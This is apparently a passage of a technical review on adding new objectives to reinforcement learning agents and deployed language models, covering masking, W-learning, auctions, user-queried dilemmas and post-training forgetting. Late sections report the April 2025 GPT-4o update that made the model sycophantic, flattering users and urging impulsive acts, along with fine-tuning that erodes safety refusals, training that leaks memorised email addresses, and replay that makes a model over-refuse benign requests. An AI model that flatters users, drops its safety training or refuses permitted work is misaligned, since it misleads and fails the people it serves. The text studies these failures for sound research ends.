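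Deschamps and colleagues added the masks to EUPG, an algorithm that adjusts the policy after a run according to the utility of the whole run. They compared this with plain EUPG and, on three of the four simulations, with EUPG plus EWC and EUPG plus gating. Gating switches off a fixed random set of units for each utility function. The agents learned 20 preferences in turn in the four-room and fruit-tree simulations, and three in Deep Sea Treasure, where the agent steers a submarine and must balance the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. The table shows the agents' average utility, after training, on a large set of randomly generated preferences.

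| Simulation | EUPG | With EWC | With gating | With soft masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Sea Treasure | 0.420 | – | – | 0.460 |
| Four rooms | 0.514 | 0.584 | 0.638 | 0.768 |
| Minecart | 0.832 | 0.781 | 0.839 | 0.871 |
| FTN | 0.269 | 0.380 | 0.265 | 0.270 |

Soft masking came first in three of the four environments, by a wide margin in the four-rooms environment. These scores mostly measure how well the agent handles preferences in general. They are weaker evidence about forgetting, because there was little forgetting to prevent. In the four-rooms environment, backward transfer was 0.030 with soft masking and 0.020 with plain EUPG.

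In FTN, each agent settled on one fruit early and stayed with it whatever the preference. The agent with EWC happened to settle on a slightly better fruit. Deschamps and colleagues attribute this improvement to extra exploration and saw similar gains from other ways of restraining the parameters. Backward transfer was close to zero for every agent because an agent that never changes its behaviour can't get worse.

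The method can't accommodate another objective. In a layer with 64 × 64 = 4,096 parameters, three objectives allow r = 16, since 16³ = 4,096. A fourth would reduce r to 8, since 8⁴ = 4,096, and almost every cell would then stand for a different parameter than before. The car's network would have to relearn its old preferences under new masks.

Soft masking has the drawback that Vamplew and Foale identified. It needs rewards for as long as the agent is in use, because EUPG chooses actions partly based on the rewards so far in the current run. The passenger with the comfort minimum would lose that protection as soon as the comfort sensor broke.

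### Which methods can add an objective

Of the methods here, only successor features and CORe3 can accommodate a new objective, and only CORe3's designers tested their method on a growing list of objectives.

| Method | New preferences | New objective | Old objective without a reward signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successor features with stored policies | Weighted sums | Yes, with one new component for each stored policy | Keeps estimates for old policies but can't evaluate new ones |
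| Conditioned network | Weighted sums | No | No |
| CORe3 | Weighted sums | Yes, with a new head | Yes, with predicted rewards |
| Soft masking | Weighted sums and other rules | No | No |

If the designers need both a new objective and a minimum level of comfort, none of these methods is enough. They could try combining CORe3's reward model with an algorithm such as EUPG, training the policy on the model's predictions from the start.

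### If nobody tells the agent about the change

All of these methods get their preferences from outside, and CORe3 also receives a signal when the set of objectives changes. Meinert and colleagues count this as a gap between such experiments and an agent that learns throughout a long deployment. Assuming such a signal is reasonable for a new moral objective, because the designers decide when to introduce it and can add the head themselves.

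A sensor can also break without the designers knowing. Suppose the comfort sensor sticks at 0 while the car still has its old three-part reward. The immediate reward for accelerating over the bump is then 0.40, compared with 0.28 for coasting and 0.16 for braking, so the car learns to accelerate, which hurts the passenger most. Unless something detected the fault, CORe3 would treat the zeros as real measurements and train the comfort head of its reward model on them, which would destroy the only record of the earlier comfort rewards. The designers should therefore keep a frozen copy of the reward model and compare its predictions with the sensor's readings. A sudden, lasting disagreement would be a reason to stop training on that sensor.

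What counts as comfort can also change. If the car later carries hospital patients, the frozen comfort head will still predict what earlier passengers liked, and making it more accurate about the old reward won't correct that.

### Predicted rewards in unfamiliar situations

The reward model learned about comfort from the places the old policy went and the actions it took. A new objective sends the car elsewhere. Suppose the car discovers that it can save energy by rolling over bumps without slowing down at all, which earns 0.5 for speed, 0.8 for cost saving and 1 for the environment. The true comfort is −1.5, so the weighted total is 0.08 and the car should coast normally for 0.77. But the old car never did this, and the model guesses a comfort of 1.2. The total then appears to be 0.94, and the car rolls over every bump at full speed. (All these numbers are invented, apart from the 0.77.)

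More driving won't correct the error, because there is no longer a comfort sensor to check the model's predictions against. Training makes such errors more likely to matter, since the agent looks for actions with high predicted rewards and will find those whose rewards the model overestimates. With an error of 2.7 on comfort, the theoretical limit on the loss is about 17, more than twice the reward the best policy gets on the whole street.

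The comparison with the oracle gives some idea of how much prediction errors reduce performance. On FTN, Grid and Hopper, CORe3 matched or came close to the oracle. On Ant it achieved only about two-thirds of the oracle's improvement over fine-tuning, although the results varied a lot between runs. These conditions favour a reward model, because a robot's speed and energy use follow directly from its movements. A passenger's comfort or a neighbourhood's sense of fairness would probably be harder to predict.

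Nijjer found that the quality of the predictions mattered a great deal in a related method, *dream rehearsal*. The agent imagines attempts at its earlier tasks, scores them with its learned reward and value predictions, and practises the best quarter. It retained all four grid puzzles in all three runs, but in none of the runs with ordinary replay. Performance on one puzzle stayed unstable until Nijjer corrected how the agent scored its imagined attempts. Its pass rate on later tests of that puzzle then rose from 27%, 19% and 42% in the three runs to 95%, 100% and 67%.

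CORe3 trains several copies of its reward model to make the predictions more robust. On Hopper, five copies worked better than fewer, and ten were no better than five. The copies' predictions are likely to differ in situations missing from their training data, so large differences could also serve as a warning. The car could avoid actions for which the predictions differ widely, or the designers could test those actions with a borrowed sensor.

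The designers can make the most direct check of the predictions while the comfort sensor still works. They would hide its readings from the agent, train it on the new objective using predicted comfort instead, and then compare the predictions with the hidden readings on the roads and manoeuvres that the new policy chooses. A small error on the old policy's trips would not be enough, because the car no longer drives that way.

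## Choosing an action when the new objective conflicts with the old ones

Even with accurate estimates for both comfort and the environment, a car may have to choose between them at a speed bump. A weighted sum settles every such conflict using weights that the designers fixed in advance. Some methods instead give each objective its own policy and add a rule for deciding which policy acts. Others have the agent ask its user.

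### One policy for each objective

Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, put several Q-learning policies inside one robot, each with its own reward function. In every state, each policy proposes an action along with a number W, and the robot takes the action with the highest W. The policies that lose then adjust their W towards what losing cost them:

new W = (1 − α) × old W + α × [Q(s, a) − (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′))]

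Here a is the action the policy proposed, while r and s′ are the reward and the next state it got instead.

On the endless street of speed bumps from the previous section, a comfort policy would brake at every bump, for an expected total of 21. Coasting once would lower that total to 20.3, so the policy's W settles at 0.7. An environmental policy would coast at every bump, for an expected total of 5. Braking once would lower that total to −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, so this policy's W settles at 1.5. The car coasts because the environmental policy has the higher W.

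W-learning suits a changing list of objectives because, when a policy is added or removed, the others keep their Q-values and relearn only their W. But the result depends on the scale of the rewards. If the designers divided the environmental rewards by three, the environmental policy's W would be 0.5 and the comfort policy would win. Humphrys intended this dependence on scale, so that designers could build strong and weak versions of the same policy. With three or more policies, the winner can also depend on which one happened to lead first.

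W-learning also relies on a wrong assumption about later actions. The comfort policy's figure of 20.3 is correct only if the car brakes at every later bump. If the environmental policy wins every time, comfort falls to 14, a loss of 7 instead of 0.7.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added the Q-values from each part of the agent instead of having the parts compete. Each part reports a Q-value for every action, and a central arbitrator picks the action with the highest total. They found that this leads to the best overall policy if each part learns with Sarsa, but not if each part learns with Q-learning. Sarsa is a variant of Q-learning that uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, instead of the highest value available. On the bumpy street, a Sarsa estimate of comfort would fall to 14 once the car coasted at every bump,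 while a Q-learning estimate would stay at 20.3.

Sarsa doesn't solve the problem of scale. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, tested a simulated rabbit with one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, the agent that added up Q-values did noticeably worse. This matters for a new moral objective because different people may have written the old rewards. Simpkins and Isbell also cite a 2006 proof that, with three or more actions, a voting rule that ignores the scale of the rewards must lack some other desirable property, such as preventing one module from always determining the action.

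Their own method, Arbi-Q, trains an arbitrator to choose which module to follow in each state. Changing the scale of the wolf module's rewards did not affect Arbi-Q. However, the arbitrator needs its own reward that measures the agent's overall good. For the rabbit, this was 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. For the car, someone would have to write a reward that already balanced comfort against the environment.

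### An auction for control

In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026), policies bid for control of the agent. Every τ steps, each policy submits a bid between 0 and β, and the highest bidder controls the agent for the next τ steps. Ties are broken at random. The algorithm then subtracts ρ times the bid from the policy's reward, for the winner only in the Winner-Pays version and for every policy in the All-Pay version. Without this penalty, the policies learned to overbid and the agent performed worse.

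A policy's bid should depend on its *control gain*, G. This is the total reward the policy can expect if it controls the next τ steps, minus the total it can expect if the rival that is worst for it controls them. If the two totals are nearly equal, the gain is small and the policy should bid little. The policies train together, and their expected totals account for the chance that rivals win later rounds. In principle this corrects the misjudgement in W-learning.

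Their first theorem covers Winner-Pays auctions with whole-number bids. It requires ρβ to be larger than every policy's control gain, so that no policy would want to bid the maximum. It also requires a margin between the highest gain and the second highest:

G₁ − G₂ > ρ

According to the theorem, the policy with the highest gain then wins in any pure Nash equilibrium, a set of fixed bids where no policy could do better by changing only its own bid.

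In the speed bump example, each auction decides one bump. The comfort policy gains 2.1 − 1.4 = 0.7 from control and the environmental policy gains 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5. With ρ = 0.25 and β = 8, ρβ is 2 and the margin of 0.8 between the two gains is more than large enough. The comfort policy would benefit from winning with a bid of 2, which deducts 0.5 from its gain, but not with a bid of 3, which deducts 0.75. The environmental policy bids 3, wins, and keeps a net gain of 0.75. If it bid 2, it would tie and expect only half of 1.5 − 0.5, or 0.5. Neither policy can do better by changing its bid, so the car coasts.

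The published proof overlooks ties, which can make the theorem fail. Suppose ρ is 0.6. Both conditions still hold, since ρβ is 4.8 and the margin of 0.8 exceeds 0.6. If both policies bid 1, the comfort policy's expected gain is (0.7 − 0.6)/2, or 0.05. It would gain nothing by bidding less and would incur a loss by bidding more. The environmental policy's expected gain is (1.5 − 0.6)/2, or 0.45, but it would gain only 0.3 if it bid 2 and won outright. Neither policy can do better by changing its bid, so a coin toss decides whether the car brakes or coasts. A margin of more than 2ρ would rule out such ties.

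The main experiment's settings also fall outside the theorem. With ρ at 0.1 and β at 6, the theorem applies only when every control gain is below 0.6, but the experiment gives a reward of 50 for reaching a target and a penalty of 50 for missing one. When two targets are about to expire, bidding the maximum can be worthwhile for both policies, so the auction can't distinguish the more urgent target.

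In All-Pay auctions, the policies have to randomise their bids. A second theorem shows that, with at least three policies, the one with the highest gain wins with probability 1 − G₂ / (2G₁). With gains of 1.5 and 0.7, and a smaller gain for a third policy, the environmental policy would win about 77% of the time.

### What the auction achieved

Shabadi and Mallik tested the method in three simulations. In Cat Feeder, a robot on a 30 × 30 grid must reach up to eight moving cats before they wander off, and its score is the number of cats fed minus the number missed. The other two are the Atari games Assault and Air-Raid, where each enemy ship counts as an objective. The table gives average scores over ten runs. Deep W-learning is a neural network version of Humphrys's method, and the single policy is an ordinary PPO agent trained on the total reward.

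| Method | Cat Feeder | Assault | Air-Raid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winner-Pays auction | 49.4 | 556 | 3,903 |
| All-Pay auction | 72.5 | 577 | 3,870 |
| Deep W-learning | −10.3 | 311 | 2,438 |
| Single policy (best version) | −14.2 | 359 | 3,549 |

The auctions clearly did better in Cat Feeder and Assault, but in Air-Raid their lead over the single policy was smaller than the spread between that policy's runs. The bidding may not explain the whole advantage. In Assault most bids were 0, so a random draw often decided which policy had control, and Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge that this was good enough there. Much of the benefit probably came from giving each policy a simpler task with its own reward.

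The most relevant result for a changing list of objectives comes from Cat Feeder. The policies trained with eight cats, but the agent still did well with up to 14. For each extra cat, the researchers added another copy of the same policy, without further training. The network could handle the longer list because a component called attention pooling condensed the descriptions of all the cats into a fixed-length summary.

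This works because all the objectives come from one family. Every cat is a target to reach, and a policy that can reach one can reach another. A new moral value usually falls outside the family of existing objectives. For example, a policy trained only for comfort has learned nothing about emissions, so copying it won't help the agent limit emissions. Shabadi and Mallik leave mixed families of objectives to future work, and suggest that some types, such as safety, might need a fixed priority over others.

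The auction also ignores how many objectives an action would serve. If three old objectives each gained 0.7 from braking, braking would be worth 2.1 in total, but the environmental policy would still win with a gain of 1.5. Shabadi and Mallik describe the same problem with one urgent cat in a corner and a crowd of less urgent ones in the opposite corner. The auction can also miss compromises, because each policy proposes what is best for its own objective. If only the smooth and frugal policies from the earlier example were bidding, the car could alternate between them but never choose the balanced one.

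### Asking the user

In *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences* (2023), Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin argue that machines should not settle some conflicts alone. Their algorithm, QSOM-MORL, extends Q-SOM by replacing each Q-value with a list of numbers, one per moral value. The agent acts alone when some action is good enough on every moral value, and otherwise asks its user.

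The agent first needs a varied set of actions to offer. In a *bootstrap phase* before deployment, it trains several *exploration profiles*, each with its own maps and Q-table. With four values, there are five profiles: one weights all the values equally, and each of the others gives 0.9 to one value and about 0.033 to each of the rest. These weights determine which noisy actions a profile keeps and which next action it uses to update its Q-values. The agent doesn't use them to choose actions after deployment. The thesis chapter *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* adds that each profile always tries the action it has tried least often in the current state, because otherwise an action might look good only because of one lucky trial.

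After this phase the agent freezes what it has learned. In any situation it has 45 actions to choose from, nine from each of five profiles. It discards the dominated actions, those outside the Pareto front. In early tests more than one action always remained, partly because a tiny advantage on one value is enough to keep an action on the front. For example, an action that scores 0.900001 on one value and 0 on the other three is not dominated by one that scores 0.9 on all four.

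The user therefore sets an *ethical threshold* for each moral value. Raw Q-values mean little to most people, so the agent divides each one by the Q-value the action would have if it had earned the maximum reward every time. A Q-value of 6 is good if the maximum is 7 (86%) but mediocre if the maximum is 11 (55%). Users can also set alternative combinations of thresholds, such as at least 60% on both ecology and well-being, or at least 80% on ecology and 50% on well-being. If no action meets the thresholds, the situation is a *dilemma*.

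In this invented example, a household wants at least 70% on comfort and 60% on sustainability:

| Action | Comfort | Sustainability | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heat fully from the national grid | 90% | 40% | Offered to the user |
| Heat partly, using the battery | 65% | 65% | Offered to the user |
| Heat partly, using the national grid | 60% | 50% | Discarded, worse than the battery on both |
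| Leave the heating off | 30% | 90% | Offered to the user |

No action meets both thresholds, so the agent asks. If the household had set its comfort threshold at 60%, the agent would have used the battery without asking.

The user's answer consists of an action and a *context*, which is a range for each of the 11 numbers the agent observes. The household might choose the battery for any evening between six and ten when the battery is at least half full. The agent then repeats that choice in every dilemma within those ranges. The researchers had tried two methods of grouping similar situations automatically, but both created too many groups, with one producing 1,826 in 10,000 steps. They concluded that users should decide which situations count as alike.

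### What happened when the agent asked

In a test on the simulated energy grid, one of the researchers played the user of a single agent for 10,000 steps. The agent asked 42 questions, most of them in the first 50 steps. Discarding dominated actions reduced the 45 options to an average of 16. Removing near-duplicates, whose parameters all differed by less than 3%, left an average of four.

The thresholds turned out so high that every step was a dilemma, so with lower ones the agent would probably have asked fewer questions. However, the user was an expert who knew what the numbers meant. The question count also doesn't show whether he would have made the same choice in the thousands of situations where the agent reused an earlier answer.

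The available actions were also limited. Chaput and colleagues generated 20 random sets of weights and had an agent follow each one. All 20 scored almost perfectly on at least one value, but the hypervolume of their scores was 0.103 out of a possible 1. They all scored only around 0.2 on environmental sustainability, so users may have had no good environmental action to choose.

The percentages shown to users may be misleading for the same reason as the estimates in W-learning. Each profile's Q-values are based on later actions following that profile's own weights, but after deployment the user's stored choices often determine those actions. If the user picks the environmental profile's action once and favours comfort for the rest of the day, the actual environmental benefit could be much lower than the percentage suggested.

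Other people have since tried the approach in a questionnaire with four mock situations, described in Chaput's talk *Apprentissage de décisions alignées sur des valeurs humaines* (2025). Respondents found the thresholds hard to set without a concrete situation in mind. Most wanted the agent to ask them to decide, with 75 responses in favour and 17 against. One person who objected gave the reason that they had "other things to do". Respondents also wanted to edit the proposed actions directly, but Chaput pointed out that this could disrupt the rest of a policy planned as a sequence.

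### Adding a value to either system

Neither Shabadi and Mallik nor Chaput and colleagues tested their method with a new kind of value, so the analysis below is based on how the methods work.

To add an environmental objective to the auction, the designers would have to train an environmental policy and then retrain the old policies' bids, because a good bid depends on what the other policies bid. They could freeze the part of each old policy that chooses actions, much as W-learning keeps its Q-values, so that the comfort policy could still drive smoothly. They would also have to put the new rewards on a scale comparable with the old ones and check that the maximum bid was still high enough. Even a perfectly preserved comfort policy doesn't help the passenger if it loses every auction, so designers should measure how often each old policy wins control, as well as how well it performs alone.

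QSOM-MORL can't take up a new value while it is running, because an agent with frozen actions can't adapt to a changed reward function. The thesis chapter acknowledges this limitation and suggests alternating between bootstrap and deployment phases. To add a fifth value, the designers could keep the five old profiles frozen, which would preserve every old action exactly. They would then have to score those actions on the new value, in a simulator or from relabelled records, and train two more profiles, one specialised in the new value and one generalist, bringing the total to 63 actions.

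The user would have to set a fifth threshold. An action would then have to pass five tests instead of four, so more situations would become dilemmas. According to the thesis chapter, fewer actions would probably dominate others as values are added, so the user would also have more options to compare.

The stored choices are the most serious problem. In a dilemma, the agent looks for a matching context before it asks the user. If it finds one, it repeats an action that the user chose before the new value existed. In the experiment, every step was a dilemma, and the 42 contexts eventually covered them all. Adding a fifth value to that agent could have had no effect on its behaviour, because with stricter thresholds it would still have repeated the same stored choices.

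When designers add a value, they should therefore treat every stored choice as provisional and have the agent ask again. Repeating 42 questions is manageable, and the agent could start with the contexts where the stored action scores worst on the new value. Designers should also store each action's actual parameters, such as how much energy to buy, because a label like "action 3 of profile 2" may refer to a different action after they retrain the maps.

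## Adding a training objective to a deployed language model

The same problem arises in products people already use. A language model is a large neural network that writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its state is the conversation so far, and its action is the next token. Developers first train the network to predict text from a huge collection, then shape its behaviour in *post-training*. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and continues with reinforcement learning, in which it receives rewards for answers it writes itself.

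### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the rewards for GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the change weakened a behaviour OpenAI wanted to keep. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

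OpenAI rewards its models for answers that are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, its published description of how they should behave. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of each user. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably added to the sycophancy.

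Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. As an invented example, suppose a candid answer earns 0.30 more total reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts this lead by 0.12. Any one change leaves the candid answer 0.18 ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer 0.06 ahead. OpenAI gave no weights and called its explanation an early assessment, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed.

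This probably happened because the model learned what the new mixture of rewards favoured, not because of catastrophic forgetting. OpenAI describes each update as new post-training, which starts from a pre-trained base model, so the new training had no earlier restraint to overwrite. Replay or a penalty on changing important parameters would not have corrected the mixture of rewards.

The tests before launch shared a weakness with the new reward. OpenAI gave the updated model to a small number of users and compared their reactions, partly by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn good ratings should do well on such a test, whether or not its answers are good for the user. The model also did well on offline tests, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because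 users seemed to like it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the ratings are good, and to explain known limitations when it announces small updates. It had previously said too little about such changes in its release notes, although it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year under the same name.

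Only a developer with the base model, the old data and the old rewards can start again from the base model, which is the full retraining described at the beginning. A company that customises someone else's finished model has to continue training that model. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes post-training as a series of rounds, each of which can erode what the model learned in earlier rounds.

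### Why a model forgets less when it learns from its own answers

How much the model forgets depends partly on who wrote the answers it trains on. In *on-policy* training, the current model writes them. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared on-policy reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning hardly changed scores on unrelated older tests, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially as performance on the new task improved.

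Their explanation is that many different policies can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model. They measure closeness by the *KL divergence*, averaged over prompts from the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) × ln(π₀(y) / π(y))

Here π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) is the trained model's probability, and the sum runs over all answers. The result is zero if the model has not changed.

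Suppose the original model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, gives one acceptable answer 30% of the time and another 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards both acceptable answers equally could cut the wrong answer to 2% and keep the other two in their old ratio, at 73.5% and 24.5%, for a divergence of 1.68. Supervised training on data that contains only the rarer acceptable answer might instead produce the wrong answer 2% of the time, the more common acceptable answer 1% and the rarer one 97%. The model is right just as often, but the divergence is 2.83.

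In a toy experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to label images of digits as odd or even, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about classifying clothes, while changes in the parameters explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%. When the researchers calculated the correct labels closest to the network's original behaviour and used them for supervised training, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. So supervised training can also preserve old skills if its examples are close enough to what the model already does.

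Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar pattern in Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model on one task and measured the average drop in accuracy on others, which included two safety tests. Their reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. For supervised training, they used correct answers written by a larger model. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement.

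| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
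| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These averages mix safety with mathematics and other skills, so they don't show how well safety alone survived.

Chen and colleagues also traced the benefit to on-policy data. A simpler reinforcement learning algorithm learned less than GRPO but caused about as little forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little forgetting if the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, but a single set written by the original model was not enough.

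They found a weaker link between forgetting and the KL divergence, though. The correlation was 0.52, so the divergence explains only about a quarter of the variation in forgetting. When they trained the smallest Llama model on general knowledge, examples from the larger model moved it further from its starting point than its own examples did (48.4 against 39.3), yet it forgot less (28.9 points against 34.6). *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes a similar case where two training methods caused almost identical drift by another measure but retained 83% and 95% of earlier performance. Low drift is a good sign, but developers still have to test the old objectives directly.

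Supervised fine-tuning can damage a model even when every training example is correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves this for a simple classifier, where fitting the style of the examples also shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers. In experiments on science questions, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits than supervised fine-tuning but learned the new task more slowly.

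### When reinforcement learning forgets too

Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. mostly measured forgetting after a single new task, but a deployed model may go through many updates. Luo, Wang et al. (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a model that reads both images and text on five tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent data sets because older ones may have been in the model's original training data, which would make forgetting look milder than it is. The table gives average accuracy on the five tasks.

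| Training method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a drift penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 |

GSPO is a newer method related to GRPO, and CPO is the researchers' own method. The results support the view that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but 14 points is still a large loss. GSPO also lowered the model's average score on outside tests from 59.5% to 50.9%.

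The usual drift penalty measures how far the model has moved on prompts from the current task. Luo and colleagues argue that it should measure drift on the old tasks, where forgetting happens. The penalty helped in the table above, but its effect on final accuracy was inconsistent across model sizes. Chen and colleagues found that it made little difference in most of their experiments, and *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) found only a modest effect.

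If H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, B the range of possible rewards and D the average drift per token on an old task, Luo and colleagues prove that the loss of reward on that task is at most

B × √(H × D / 2)

For answers of up to 1,000 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, a drift of 0.0001 per token allows a loss of up to 0.22. The actual loss may be far smaller, but tiny changes to each token can add up over a long answer.

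CPO needs no old data. After each task, it records which parameters changed most and penalises further changes to them. It assumes that these parameters matter most to the task. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen parameters hardly helped. But as with EWC, the protected parameters may be the ones that have to change to meet a new moral objective. Measuring drift on old prompts has a similar drawback, because a new value often requires a different answer to an old prompt. Developers would have to leave such prompts out of the measurement.

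### Harmless data can weaken safety training

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but later training can undo this even when the new data is unrelated to safety. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treated this as a continual learning problem, with safety as the first task and a customer's data as the second. They trained LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 harmless mathematics problems. Afterwards, the model gave unsafe answers to 66% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on film reviews instead did much less damage.

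They then tried several established protections. Dark Experience Replay (DER) mixes in stored safety examples and keeps the model's output scores on them close to those of the original safe model. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's internal representations of the new data close to the old ones, without storing any examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer and the accuracy on the mathematics task.

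| Method | Unsafe after mathematics | Unsafe after film reviews | Unsafe after programming | Mathematics accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% |

DER needed only 250 stored safety examples for the mathematics task, and its mathematics accuracy was 2.8 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. When 20% of the new data was harmful, 3.5% of the DER model's answers to harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 55.6% for LwF.

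However, DER made the model too cautious. In tests with 10% harmful data, the model trained with DER refused 14.4% of requests that only looked harmful, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who measured only safety would have missed this loss of helpfulness. DER also preserves old refusals even if the developer no longer wants them. If the new objective is to answer medical questions that the model used to refuse, the developer first has to remove or rewrite the stored examples of those refusals.

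Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that such protections survive. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) describes models trained to answer factual questions that never involved an email address. The models became more likely to reveal real addresses memorised during earlier training. One model's score on a general knowledge test showed no lasting decline, so the test did not detect the loss of privacy.

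Developers can also prepare for later updates during the original safety training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes training for policies whose safety reward stays high when the model changes slightly. In tests on two models, this preserved more of the safety reward during later fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. Choosing the later training examples carefully may also help. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), training on examples that produced very large parameter changes left a model whose safety collapsed after small disturbances, while training on examples that produced moderate changes left it about as robust as before.

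### Learning preferences that change

In safety experiments, researchers usually assume that the old behaviour is still right. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), another survey, points out that the target can change, because people's idea of good behaviour changes and they sometimes disagree about it. Researchers working on *continual alignment* try to teach a model new preferences while keeping the older ones that still apply.

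Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) motivate *CPPO* with the COVID-19 pandemic, when government policies and public attitudes changed from one stage to the next. CPPO gives each answer the model writes one weight for learning and another for retention. The weights depend on how likely the model was to write the answer and how well a reward model scores it.

| Probability of the answer | Reward | Learning weight | Retention weight |
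| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | Raised | Raised |
| High | Low | Raised | Lowered |
| Low | High | Raised | Lowered |
| Low | Low | Lowered | Lowered |

The second row is the most useful when values change. CPPO gives less protection to an old habit that now earns a low reward, whereas EWC would protect it because it mattered before. But CPPO assumes that the updated reward model still scores answers to old prompts roughly as the previous one did. This is reasonable if only the topic changes, but not if people now judge the same answer differently. If the new reward model measured only the new value, CPPO would also give less protection to old habits that served the other values.

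The experiment changed only the topic of the posts between its two training stages. A small language model learned from human preferences to summarise online posts about relationships, and then posts about 28 other subjects, such as books and cooking. The researchers scored the summaries with a separate, larger reward model trained on all the preferences. During the second stage, the score on relationship posts fell by 0.08 with ordinary PPO but rose by about 0.16 with CPPO. The better version of CPPO finished with an overall score of 3.21, compared with 2.67 for retraining on both sets of data.

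The model that supplies the rewards can forget too. Its accuracy in predicting which relationship summaries people preferred fell from 74.4% to 69.7% after it learned the second set of preferences. With a penalty on changing important parameters, accuracy fell only to 72.0%. Designers who use learned rewards therefore have to test the reward model as well as the agent.

Two other methods also protect earlier behaviour. *COPR* (2024) keeps the model close to the best policies for earlier preferences and outperformed other continual learning methods in a comparison that included human judgements. *LifeAlign* (2025) restricts training on new preferences so that it disturbs previously learned behaviour less. With either method, someone must still decide which earlier preferences remain valid.

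### Replacing a selfish strategy with a moral one

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, wrote values explicitly into the reward function, whereas most of this research leaves them implicit in human ratings. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

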